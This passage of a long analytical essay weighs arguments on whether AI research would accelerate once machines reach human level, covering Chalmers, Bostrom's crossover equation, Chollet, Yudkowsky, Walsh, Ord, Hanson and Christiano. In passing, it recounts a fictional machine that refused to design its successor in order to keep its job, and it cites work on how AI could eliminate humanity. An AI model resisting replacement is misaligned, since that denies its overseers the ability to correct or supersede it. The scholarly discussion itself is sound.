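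The whole sequence depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that modest differences between people seem to produce enormous differences in what they design. He suggests that Alan Turing's advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This is a single example, and it favors the thesis too much, because many people contributed to the computer and most people of great ability have designed nothing comparable.

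Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for people who, like Riemer and Peter, deny that intelligence is a single scale. It needs only some capacity that amplifies itself. Programming ability is a candidate, because a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. Chalmers leaves open whether the ability to do science or make peace would rise with it. On this version, a machine could begin the process without matching humans in general.

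Some obstacles, called defeaters, could still stop an intelligence explosion. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might not want to build such machines, governments might prevent it, or the machines might decline to create successors. Chalmers considers the motivational defeaters the most likely to stop an explosion. Good had already come across one in a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better machine because it didn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

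Vinge argued that human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable and that people could influence only its initial conditions. Chalmers heard a similar opinion from cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They generally agreed that the United States government would not try to stop such machines from being built, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first. Chalmers thinks a government might well try, though it isn't obvious that it could succeed indefinitely.

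### McDermott's objection

In 2012 the journal that had published Chalmers's article published his reply to 26 commentaries. By his count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of the sceptics engaged with the argument in detail. One of the three, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, objected in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) that machines could keep improving for ever and still not get very far if each gain were smaller than the last by a constant factor.

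Suppose that the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third gains 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the combined gains approach a limit of about 1.21 times the original designer's intelligence, so no machine ever reaches a 22 per cent improvement. Chalmers used these percentages in 2010 to illustrate diminishing returns, which he considered perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

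In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that McDermott has overlooked a definition. A machine counts as AIₙ₊₁ only if it exceeds AIₙ by at least a fixed positive amount, δ. Repeated gains of at least δ eventually exceed any finite limit, so McDermott's shrinking series isn't the one the argument describes.

This is logically correct, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. In the example, δ is 10 per cent and the next machine gains only 5, so it doesn't qualify as AI₂. The argument is still valid, but its premise that every AIₙ will produce an AIₙ₊₁ is false at the first step. Chalmers accepts that someone can question this premise, and claims only that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so.

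McDermott also objected that the premise relies on extendible methods, and that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that extendibility matters only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. He describes his argument accurately, but the same doubt applies to the proportionality thesis, which has to hold over many generations of machines even if no single method has to.

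The matter is hard to settle by thinking about intelligence in general, because the answer depends on how one measures it. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks for a measure that fits people's intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions come from comparing people with one another and with animals, and may be little help in judging whether one superhuman machine is 10 per cent or 5 per cent more intelligent than another. Measurements of how research effort turns into better machines are more promising evidence.

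### Bostrom's rate equation and the crossover

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) avoids the word "singularity", which he thinks has collected too many meanings, and asks how fast a machine's intelligence would rise. His answer takes the form of a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured by how much of that effort a given gain requires. The rate of improvement doubles if optimisation power doubles or recalcitrance halves.

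The effort comes from three sources, which Bostrom adds together: the system itself, the project that is building it, and the rest of the world, including chip makers and academic researchers. At the start the system contributes almost nothing. As it becomes more capable its share rises, and it passes the crossover when

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

This comparison closes the gap in Good's argument because it measures the machine against the combined effort of everyone working to improve it, rather than one clever person.

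The crossover matters because the system then supplies most of the effort to improve itself, and each improvement adds directly to that effort. In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort stays constant and at first doubles the system's capability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. At the crossover, the system's own effort matches the outside effort, so total effort has doubled, and it keeps rising as the system improves. The next doubling of capability takes about seven and a half months. In this model, capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, which is called a finite-time singularity.

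By the same equation, the system does about 9 per cent of the improving some 44 months before the crossover, and people do the rest. Only about 15 months after the crossover, the system does about 91 per cent. These dates depend heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant, capability would only grow exponentially, and if it rose quickly enough, progress could slow down even with machines doing nearly all the work.

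The crossover point in the equation depends on how much the machine contributes to the single task of improving itself and how much everyone else contributes to that task, not on whether the machine has reached human level.

Suppose that 2,000 researchers build one very expensive machine that works as well as one of them. It would contribute 1/2,001 of the total effort. To reach the crossover alone, a machine would have to outwork all 2,000 researchers, which would put it far above human level. If the project could afford to run several thousand human-level machines at once, the crossover might come as soon as machines reached human level. It might come even before then if a machine was superb at writing training code and designing experiments but couldn't follow a joke or run a small shop.

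Chalmers also allows for such an early start. He says a system far below human level overall could start the process if it were able to improve itself. His theoretical example is the "Gödel machines" of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which nobody had implemented by 2010. He adds, however, that humans are still the clearest practical case of a system able to build something more intelligent than itself.

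The outsiders' effort can change as well. Bostrom expects a promising project to attract money, and perhaps rivals, especially once its system passes human level. The project might then hire another 2,000 researchers. This would speed up the improvement but also move the crossover further away, because the machine's contribution would have to exceed that of more people. Fast progress near human level could therefore come mostly from people's work.

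### How long people would keep the lead

If any of these writers is right, machines will go beyond human level, but the writers differ greatly on how soon. Good puts the next stage at one doubling of the budget, Vinge at "shortly thereafter", and Chalmers at some decades, with years as a reasonable guess. Bostrom considers routes from human level to superintelligence that take anything from minutes to centuries. If the interval is a few months, historians may not care whether the singularity began at its start or its end, but if it is thirty years, people could spend most of a career improving machines that were already their equals.

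Machines would eventually take over the work of improving AI, but people could still contribute. Just past the crossover, people would still be doing nearly half the work. Machines might also become better designers than people before or after the crossover, since it depends on how much of the work they do rather than how good their designs are. A machine might produce the best designs in the world but be too expensive to run for more than an hour a day, so people would still do most of the improving. Or cheap machines might do nine-tenths of the work while a few people supplied the ideas that the machines couldn't.

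The least secure part of the view is the step from human-level machines to machines that design better machines than people can. Good relies on a guess about cost for this step. Chalmers expects that people will be able to extend whatever method got them to human level, and in Bostrom's account people may still be doing most of the work at this stage. A critic can accept everything these writers claim about ultraintelligent machines and still doubt that a machine only as good as its makers would help them much in building one.

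## The view that people would still have to do the improving

People have always had human-level intelligence, and AI has still been hard for them to build. Thousands of researchers have needed most of a century to get as far as the machines of 2026. It isn't obvious why adding one more mind of the same ability, running on a computer, should suddenly make the work go faster.

Writers hold this view for different reasons. Some point to how many minds it takes to build AI. Others doubt that a mind can understand itself well enough to improve itself, that it can achieve much apart from the society around it, or that a machine can tell which questions deserve an answer. Any of these reasons could be right even if the others are wrong.

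### One more researcher

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made the parity argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a whole civilisation, rather than any individual, would build superhuman AI. Asking whether that AI could then develop one greater than itself, he answered, "No, no more than any of us can." Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this line in his passage-by-passage response to the essay, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017).

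Chollet was writing about superhuman machines, but the argument is more persuasive when the machine is only a person's equal. It then runs as follows:

1. A human-level machine is as good at improving AI as one capable person, and no better.
2. No capable person, working alone, could have built today's AI. It took a whole field several decades.
3. One more capable person hardly changes the pace of that field.
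4. So one human-level machine hardly changes it either, and people go on doing nearly all the work.

The first premise is close to a definition, but it leaves open which person the machine equals. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and his fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel consider a machine just bright enough to run a household. Many people would be no use in an AI laboratory, and such a machine might not be either. If all human-level machines were like that, Loosemore and Goertzel would expect only "growth as usual", because research would still depend on how deeply and how fast people can think. This is a large concession, since they think an intelligence explosion is very likely. They expect one only from a machine that can compete with the best human researchers.

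The second premise is true, but its importance is easy to overstate. The early researchers had weak computers and no working example to copy. A human-level machine and its human colleagues would both start from a design that already works, the machine's own, and would only have to find the next improvement. The long history of AI is therefore a poor guide to how long the next step will take either of them, and having a working design gives neither an advantage over the other.

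The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which treats the machine as one researcher working at a person's speed for roughly a person's salary. Whether the premise also holds for thousands of fast copies can be checked with arithmetic.

A commenter called antigonus stated the argument more precisely in a comment on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. Let f(x, y) be the time that a mind of intelligence x needs to build a mind of intelligence y. Nearly everyone accepts that a more intelligent designer is a better one, which means that f(x, y) falls as x rises and y stays the same. But an intelligence explosion requires f(x, x + 1) to fall as x rises, so that each mind takes less time to build a more intelligent one than the previous mind took.

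Suppose people are at level 100 and need 50 years to build a machine at level 110. That machine then needs 50 years to build one at level 120, which would have taken people 200 years. The machine is four times as fast as people at this job, but the second step takes as long as the first, so there is no acceleration. If the first machine is only at level 100, it has no advantage over people, because the time needed depends only on the builder's level and the level of the machine being built.

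The same commenter found a weakness in David Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. Turing's greater intelligence let him design a computer, which most people could not do, but the computer was far less intelligent than he was. The example shows that intelligence helps people build things well below their own level, but not that it helps them build something above it.

This shows that "smarter designers design better" isn't enough to establish acceleration from human level onwards, and that anyone who expects acceleration has to say where it would come from. It doesn't prove that f(x, x + 1) stays level or rises.

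### Reading the code without understanding it

One popular answer is that a machine could read its own code, find the slow or clumsy parts and rewrite them, whereas a person can't inspect her own neurons.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people are already in much the same position. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he observes that human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, but still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Even if they did, they would have to work out which changes would help, and allow for the effects of upbringing and education. He concludes that human-level ability may not be enough for self-improvement, and that nobody knows how far above that level a machine would have to be to get past what he calls the "complexity barrier".

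Machines may never understand themselves well enough to improve themselves. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post, raises the possibility that no mind can handle its own complexity, whatever its level of intelligence. A more intelligent mind may also be more complicated, and so find itself just as baffling as we find ourselves.

Loosemore and Goertzel agree that self-understanding matters, calling it the one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion. But they think any human-level machine would have it, because some people will understand the design of the first such machine, and a machine with every human intellectual ability could understand it too.

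That reasoning applies to a machine that engineers have designed part by part. It applies only partly to modern AI, because engineers design the training procedure, which then produces the model's weights. They can explain what each step of the procedure does, but mostly not how those billions of numbers enable the model to write a sonnet or check a proof. So a model that matched its makers in every way would understand how they had trained it but still largely not understand how it thinks.

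The comparison with DNA holds quite well for the weights, then, but much less well for the training procedure, which is what researchers usually change. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing that genes existed, by sowing seed from the best plants and looking at the next harvest. AI researchers can work in a similar way. They alter the procedure, train a small model, measure it, and keep the change if the result is better. People couldn't do this with their own DNA even if the law allowed it, because each trial would take about twenty years.

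A human-level machine could run the same experiments without understanding its own thoughts. But it would have to find improvements by trial and error, so its progress would depend on how many trials it could run. If it knew why it was bad at physics, it might fix the fault in one attempt instead of a thousand.

The argument also assumes that the machine has to work on itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defends a version of this assumption, that recursive self-improvement depends on self-reference, and examines what formal capacity a system needs for its improvements to compound and not degenerate. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also counts building an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement, and a machine that does this needs to understand the new system's training more than its own workings.

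When improvement runs through a whole laboratory, no person or AI system in it has to understand all the rest, just as no engineer understands every part of an airliner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of improvement, but it also makes two points that help the sceptics. More participation by AI doesn't by itself show that sustained improvement is under way, and a better component doesn't necessarily make the whole laboratory better at research.

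### Intelligence outside the head

Chollet's essay rests on the claim that intelligence depends on a body and surroundings, so nobody could keep making a "brain in jar" more intelligent without changing anything around it. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, because it comes prepared for hands, a mouth and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.

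On this view, most human intelligence is in books, computers, mathematics and science, which billions of people have built up over thousands of years, rather than in human brains. No individual could therefore build a superhuman AI, and according to Chollet, a superhuman AI couldn't build an AI better than itself either. It would contribute to civilisation, as people do, and civilisation would use its contributions to build better AI. He adds that people with very high IQs don't solve correspondingly enormous problems or take over the world, so a better brain evidently isn't worth much by itself. In his opinion, brains were never an important bottleneck in AI research.

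Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience and surroundings, and asks how much it needs. A machine that took three days to get used to an octopus's body would still need "some amount" of experience, but so little that it would hardly be an obstacle. He also thinks the evidence from gifted people is weak, because all human brains have nearly the same size and design. It would similarly have been a mistake to infer that people would never build rockets because the cleverest chimpanzees don't.

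Yudkowsky's main example is the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of it over many generations, through recorded games and through masters who taught children. No one could reinvent that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and ended up playing far better than the best humans. If a machine can overtake everything civilisation has learned about Go, Yudkowsky asks, why couldn't one overtake what civilisation has learned about reasoning, or about building AI?

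He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Human minds don't combine very efficiently, partly because speech is a slow way to connect them, so a thousand people may be much less than a thousand times as good as one. On the claim that brains are not a bottleneck, he imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster. He guesses that progress might still rise fiftyfold, even with experiments holding them back.

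These examples refute the general rule that no single system can outdo civilisation at anything, but they are less convincing about AI research. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of Go and learned for certain, at the end of every game, whether it had won. A researcher with a new idea for training a model has to pay for computing time to test it, and a good result on a small model may not carry over to a large one. People also designed AlphaGo Zero, on computers supplied by a very large industry, so the example doesn't show that a machine could do without the human tradition in engineering as it did without the one in Go.

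Yudkowsky's two games are also limited as evidence because AlphaGo Zero was much better at Go than any person, and Kasparov was better than any of the people he played against. They count against Chollet, who denied that even a superhuman AI could build an AI better than itself, but they don't address the narrower parity argument. A closer comparison for that argument would have been one ordinary club player against thousands of others, and he would probably have lost.

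Where intelligence does depend on its surroundings, they needn't favour people. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that a system trying to improve its own predictions would mainly need faster hardware and better data, whose cost depends on the outside world and not just on how clever the system is. This supports Chollet, though the paper admits that the argument isn't decisive. But a machine trained on a large share of what people have written already has much of the "external" intelligence that Chollet describes in our books and tools, and it can search a library far faster than a person can.

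### Walsh, Yampolskiy and the human-level threshold

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects machines to surpass people, and in 2016 he thought it would take 30 or 40 years. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he disputes only that such a machine would then redesign itself until its intelligence grew exponentially. He writes that there might be superhuman machines without runaway growth, but "we might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves."

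Walsh gives six arguments. A year later, Yampolskiy matched each one to a point in his own 2015 paper, then responded to both Walsh and that paper. He concluded that a singularity was more likely than Walsh thought, but not certain.

The first argument uses Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster. Walsh argues that faster chips alone won't make a machine intelligent, just as speed alone won't teach the dog chess. Yampolskiy replies that with thousands of years of training the dog might play a decent game, because its brain is a neural network much like ours, and people who lack most of their brain have had close to normal abilities. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a different reply from the researcher Kaj Sotala, that powerful mental representations could quickly improve the quality of a machine's thinking as well as its speed. Neither reply is needed if the machine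 is already at human level, because it could then do research as a human researcher does, only faster.

Walsh considers his argument from "meta-intelligence" one of the strongest. He distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning greatly improved speech recognition, but speech-recognition programs haven't improved deep learning, which people had to do by thinking hard. In an excerpt from his later book *2062*, published by Scroll.in, he gives the example of Baidu's Deep Speech 2, a system that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. It would take just as long to learn Mandarin again, whereas people, he says, become better learners as they learn new tasks. Even so, he thinks people have improved their own minds only modestly, and most still find learning a second language as painfully slow as ever.

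Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent machine is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. Since nobody knows whether it is possible, he calls this objection probably the strongest. His reply relies on a definition, and a similar argument could be made for human-level machines, because a machine that can do all intellectual work can do AI research. That definition doesn't cover Deep Speech 2, which could only transcribe speech. Walsh's distinction is a good reason not to infer self-improvement from success at transcription or chess. It matters less for a system that is skilled at writing and testing training code, because that work is nearly the same as improving the learner.

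Three arguments concern limits, and Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree mostly about how near those limits are. Walsh expects diminishing returns, but Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Walsh also points to physical limits on any thinking machine, which Yampolskiy thinks may be too distant to matter. Both agree that no machine will solve undecidable problems, though Yampolskiy doesn't see why a superintelligence would have to.

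Walsh calls the remaining argument "anthropocentric". Many accounts of the singularity treat human intelligence as a tipping point, and he asks what makes it so special. Intelligence ranges from the cockroach through the mouse to humans, and human abilities vary, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin both found that people were less special than they had assumed, and Walsh expects us to learn the same from AI. He doesn't deny that there may be a tipping point somewhere, but he sees no reason why it should be at our level.

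One argument is that people are the only animals able to design new minds, so human-level intelligence could be the lowest level from which runaway improvement can start. Walsh replies that this assumes its conclusion, because nobody knows whether people are intelligent enough to design a machine that could start the process. They might build a machine more intelligent than themselves that still couldn't improve on itself.

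The excerpt from *2062* also argues that the tipping point is probably at or above the human level of intelligence. If it were below that level, people could probably simulate a machine at the tipping point, use the simulation to build a cleverer machine, and so begin the process today. Walsh assumes they haven't begun. The tipping point may be far above the human level, in which case people might not be clever enough to build the machine that would take over from them.

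This view is based too much on what people can do in principle rather than in practice. A person can carry out any computer program with pencil and paper, but nobody will live long enough to finish a large one. A machine less intelligent than people, but very cheap and very fast, might therefore start a process that people could describe but not carry out. Chollet would also reject the assumption that the process hasn't begun. In his view, people have long used their tools to make better tools, and AI is only the latest stage.

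Yampolskiy defends human level on different grounds. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute a function on the natural numbers if and only if some Turing machine (Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer) can. This makes a person equivalent to a universal Turing machine, one that can imitate all the others, which Yampolskiy considers very special. But given unlimited memory, a home computer from 1980 would also be universal, and so would a patient child with a rule book. Universality concerns what a system could eventually compute, not how quickly, and it doesn't distinguish a leading AI researcher from a machine that nobody expects to cause a singularity.

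His earlier view was more cautious and probably better. In 2015 he wrote that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for recursive self-improvement. He thought it would be about human level, but allowed that it could be lower or higher.

Walsh has the stronger argument. His conclusion that nothing special happens at human level counts against placing the singularity there, but it counts equally against the parity argument. That argument supposes that a machine contributes almost nothing until it is better than people, because until then people could have done the same work themselves. If he is right, there is no reason for a machine to become useful only beyond human level.

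Machines much less intelligent than people have long been useful. A compiler has no general intelligence, yet a programmer with one can write far more than a programmer who must produce every machine instruction by hand. The compiler helps because it is fast, cheap and accurate at one part of the job. A machine with general intelligence at or somewhat below human level could help with AI research for the same reasons.

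The parity argument also has a problem with Walsh's question about which human level people mean. If the machine equals an average person, the argument is right, but trivially, because the machine can't do AI research. If it equals the best AI researcher alive, "one more capable person" is an odd description of it, because very few people are that capable. A real machine would also be unlikely to equal any person at every task. It would be better than human researchers at some parts of the work and worse at others, and they could give it the parts it was better at.

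The parity argument still holds for a machine that matches one typical researcher in strengths, speed and cost, but there is little reason to expect such a machine.

### Choosing the question

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks AI has hardly touched two parts of intellectual work that are greater than proof, asking the right questions and opening new fields. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on calculation, until computers did it for them, and in the last 40 years software has taken over much of the routine algebra. AI is now starting to do the same with proof.

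One line of a journal page has room for more possible mathematical statements than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a millionth of a second, but took the statements in order, would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. A quick way of judging how interesting each statement is wouldn't help, because there are too many to look at. A mathematician somehow goes more or less directly to a good question, and almost all the bad ones never come to mind.

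Ord tries to measure how much information a question already specifies. If a statement contains n bits of information, the question of whether it is true contains n − 1, and the yes-or-no answer supplies the last one. For a conjecture of 100 bits, 99 are in the question. The calculation is neat, but it doesn't measure difficulty, because the last bit can take a century to find and anyone can write down 99 meaningless bits.

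New fields are rarer and matter more. Mathematicians didn't work out the geometry of curved spaces and higher dimensions until the nineteenth century, two thousand years after Euclid, though Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon with drawings in the sand. He sees very little evidence that present AI can do work like this, though he doesn't claim to know that it can't. There is no good test for the quality of a question, so there is no good reward to train a model on.

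There are far more ways to change a training procedure than anyone could test, so AI researchers use their knowledge of the subject to choose a few to try. If machines can't make that choice, people will still have to do the most important part of the work, however much of the rest they hand over.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel admires Ord's essay but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, without being able to ask deep questions. (He means OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.) He argues that this kind of problem-solving ability will matter more in AI research than in mathematics.

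Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures may be worth less to them than one new concept. AI companies want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models cleverer, and they don't care about theory for its own sake. Patel says the AI progress of the last fifteen years needed little theory. A machine that worked through thousands of well-defined ideas, most of them dull, might therefore be very useful to an AI company even if it disappointed mathematicians.

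His example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which was published in 2017. According to his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism. A tireless machine that had read everything might have combined the known ideas sooner than people did.

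The example can support either side. Many able people had the pieces for two years and didn't combine them. They may have lacked the patience to try every combination, in which case a machine would have helped. Or they may have lacked the judgement to see that this combination was worth the computing time, in which case a machine without judgement would have missed it too.

Someone also has to recognise an advance, and in mathematics that can be very slow. In the interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos discuss how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. In another interview, Patel and the mathematician Terence Tao discuss how anyone would notice a new unifying concept among a lot of poor AI output. Checking is quicker in AI research because a laboratory can train a model with and without a change and compare the scores. This works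 well when the aim is to get the same ability with less computing, but when the aim is a cleverer model, somebody first has to decide what the scores should measure. A change can also raise a score without making the model better at much else.

Ord allows that AI may take over this work, perhaps very swiftly. His argument is a reason to think that human-level AI is further away than one might guess from a list of solved problems. It can't show that AI research would still need people once machines had reached human level, because a machine that couldn't choose questions as well as a person wouldn't be at human level.

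## The view that people and machines improve AI together, with no single turning point

Machines could become good at answering questions long before they could choose which ones to work on. Until then, people and machines would improve AI together, with machines gradually doing a larger share of the work. On this view, no date would stand out as the singularity, and reaching human level would be one stage among many.

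### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) gave an early account of such a partnership. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was the fig tree, which only one kind of insect pollinates. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would depend on each other as closely. He contrasted this with automated systems in which operators did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and so were there "more to help than to be helped".

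In 1957 Licklider kept a record of how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once took several hours to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to compare them. If a computer had done that 85 per cent instantly, the other 15 per cent would still have taken as long as before, so he could have worked at most about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15). He studied only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical.

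Licklider expected people to set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle situations too rare for anyone to have planned for. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models and test them against data. Der Spiegel (2026) described a similar division of work 66 years later, with people still deciding which part of the code an AI should improve and AI still poor at evaluating its own results.

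Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future, but he expected an interim in which people and computers worked as partners. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human intellectual history. If the partnership began on his schedule, in 1965, it had lasted 61 years by 2026.

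### Kurzweil's sixteen years

Ray Kurzweil puts the singularity about 16 years after human-level AI. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045, his date for the singularity. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates.

Kurzweil's test for human-level machine intelligence, which he expected in 2029, is whether a computer can pass the Turing test. A single machine could do that, but his singularity requires enough machine intelligence to transform human life, so he put it 16 years later, in 2045. He expected machine computation to exceed the capacity of all living human brains by the early 2030s, and machine intelligence in 2045 to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. A billionfold increase is roughly 30 doublings, so to fit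 it between 2032 and 2045, machine intelligence would have to double about every five months.

Kurzweil also expects people to become partly machine during those years, as implants and microscopic robots in their brains gradually do more of their thinking. This makes it harder to say whether people or machines are improving AI. Suppose an implant does half of a researcher's thinking, and she has an idea for a better training method. It makes little sense to ask whether a person or a machine thought of it. The implant might later do 99 per cent of the computation behind her research, even though she would still be the person employed to do it.

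David Chalmers counts people with electronic parts in their cognitive systems as artificial. Kurzweil expects the intelligence that emerges to still represent human civilisation. The two could therefore agree on everything that happens in a laboratory but disagree about whether people are still improving AI.

The merger is the least supported part of Kurzweil's forecast. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the spaces inside the brain are too small for such robots. He also thought Kurzweil confused the fast growth of biological data with the much slower growth of biological understanding. Researchers in 2026 still use their models through a screen and a keyboard, so people and machines are still easy to distinguish.

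### Improvement spread across an economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would improve mainly within one project or across many groups. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might find a few deep insights and then improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. Hanson thought no single system would hold enough of the necessary knowledge. In his view, a mind's abilities come mostly from a very large number of separately useful pieces, which many groups produce and which spread between them through sales, copying and leaks.

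Suppose a laboratory produces 2 per cent of the knowledge and tools it relies on and gets the rest from outside. If its AI makes the laboratory's own part twice as good, the total rises by only 2 per cent. To double the total, the AI would have to improve or replace what everybody else supplies. In Hanson's view, the economy as a whole improves itself, and both people and machines work throughout it.

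Hanson didn't expect this to be slow. The world economy grew much faster after the spread of farming, and faster again after the rise of industry. He thought a similar jump might make the economy double in a month or less. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers this less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But the argument about scattered knowledge doesn't depend on emulation.

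The lead one group has over another is better evidence. In CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that American companies are still several months ahead of China. That fits Hanson's view that rivals soon learn what the leader knows. Yudkowsky could reply that several months would be plenty of time for a system that doubled its ability every week. So the evidence supports Hanson only if self-improvement is slow compared with how fast knowledge spreads.

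Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the main defender of gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself. Somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and it will already be useful enough to change the world. An extremely intelligent machine will then enter an economy that slightly less intelligent machines have already transformed.

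Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At a more familiar rate of 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore break with economic history, and some people would call it a singularity.

His argument depends on a machine's value rising fairly smoothly with its ability. That would hold if AI research is like Licklider's working day, in which every task a machine takes over saves some time. But research may be more like a bridge, which carries no traffic until it reaches the far bank. A machine that could do 95 per cent of the research might then leave progress much as it was, until a small improvement supplied the rest and people suddenly had nothing left to do. The disagreement over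 gradual change is partly about which comparison fits AI research better.

In "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman described a gradual singularity. He wrote that scientists already said they were two or three times as productive as before, and that the most significant use of AI might be to speed up AI research. If people could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", he added, progress would obviously be very different.

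Doing a decade's research in a year is a speed-up of 10, and doing it in a month is a speed-up of 120. Altman started from a speed-up of two or three, which is hearsay about individual scientists, and he doesn't explain how it would grow to 10 or 120. The essay is more convincing as a description of how a huge change can feel ordinary. He expected wonders to "become routine, and then table stakes", which would explain why people living through a singularity might never notice a turning point.

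### What researchers expected after human level

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied, and the median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for 30.

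AI Impacts asked a similar question in a 2022 survey, which 738 researchers answered at least in part. Its starting point was stricter: high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task and takes cost into account. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of reaching that level. AI Impacts also described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 54 per cent gave the argument for this loop at least an even chance of being broadly right.

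These surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. They show that most of these researchers didn't expect an overnight change, and Kurzweil's 16 years falls between the two periods in the Müller and Bostrom question. But the questions are about when machines would surpass people. Someone could answer "within 30 years" whether they expected machines to do all the research in that time or people to do most of it.

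Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent survey, conducted in 2025, in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research. Twenty considered the risk "severe and urgent". With only 25 people, the exact proportions mean little. "Could" also covers anything from near certainty to a remote possibility, so those 23 experts might still expect people and machines to work together on AI for decades first.

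### Five levels of self-improvement

Researchers have begun to divide the handover of AI improvement from people to machines into levels. On 10 September 2026, a group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions posted a preprint, "The Last AI Built by Humans". It had not gone through peer review when Live Science reported on it in *Could AI ever build itself?* on 30 October.

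The group proposes five levels. At the first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it chooses how to improve itself, and at the third, it works out what new information or experience it needs. At the fourth, according to CNA's summary, it adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth, it keeps refining the methods of improving AI. The group gave no timetable and expects the pace to vary by field, with software engineering well ahead of robotics and scientific discovery.

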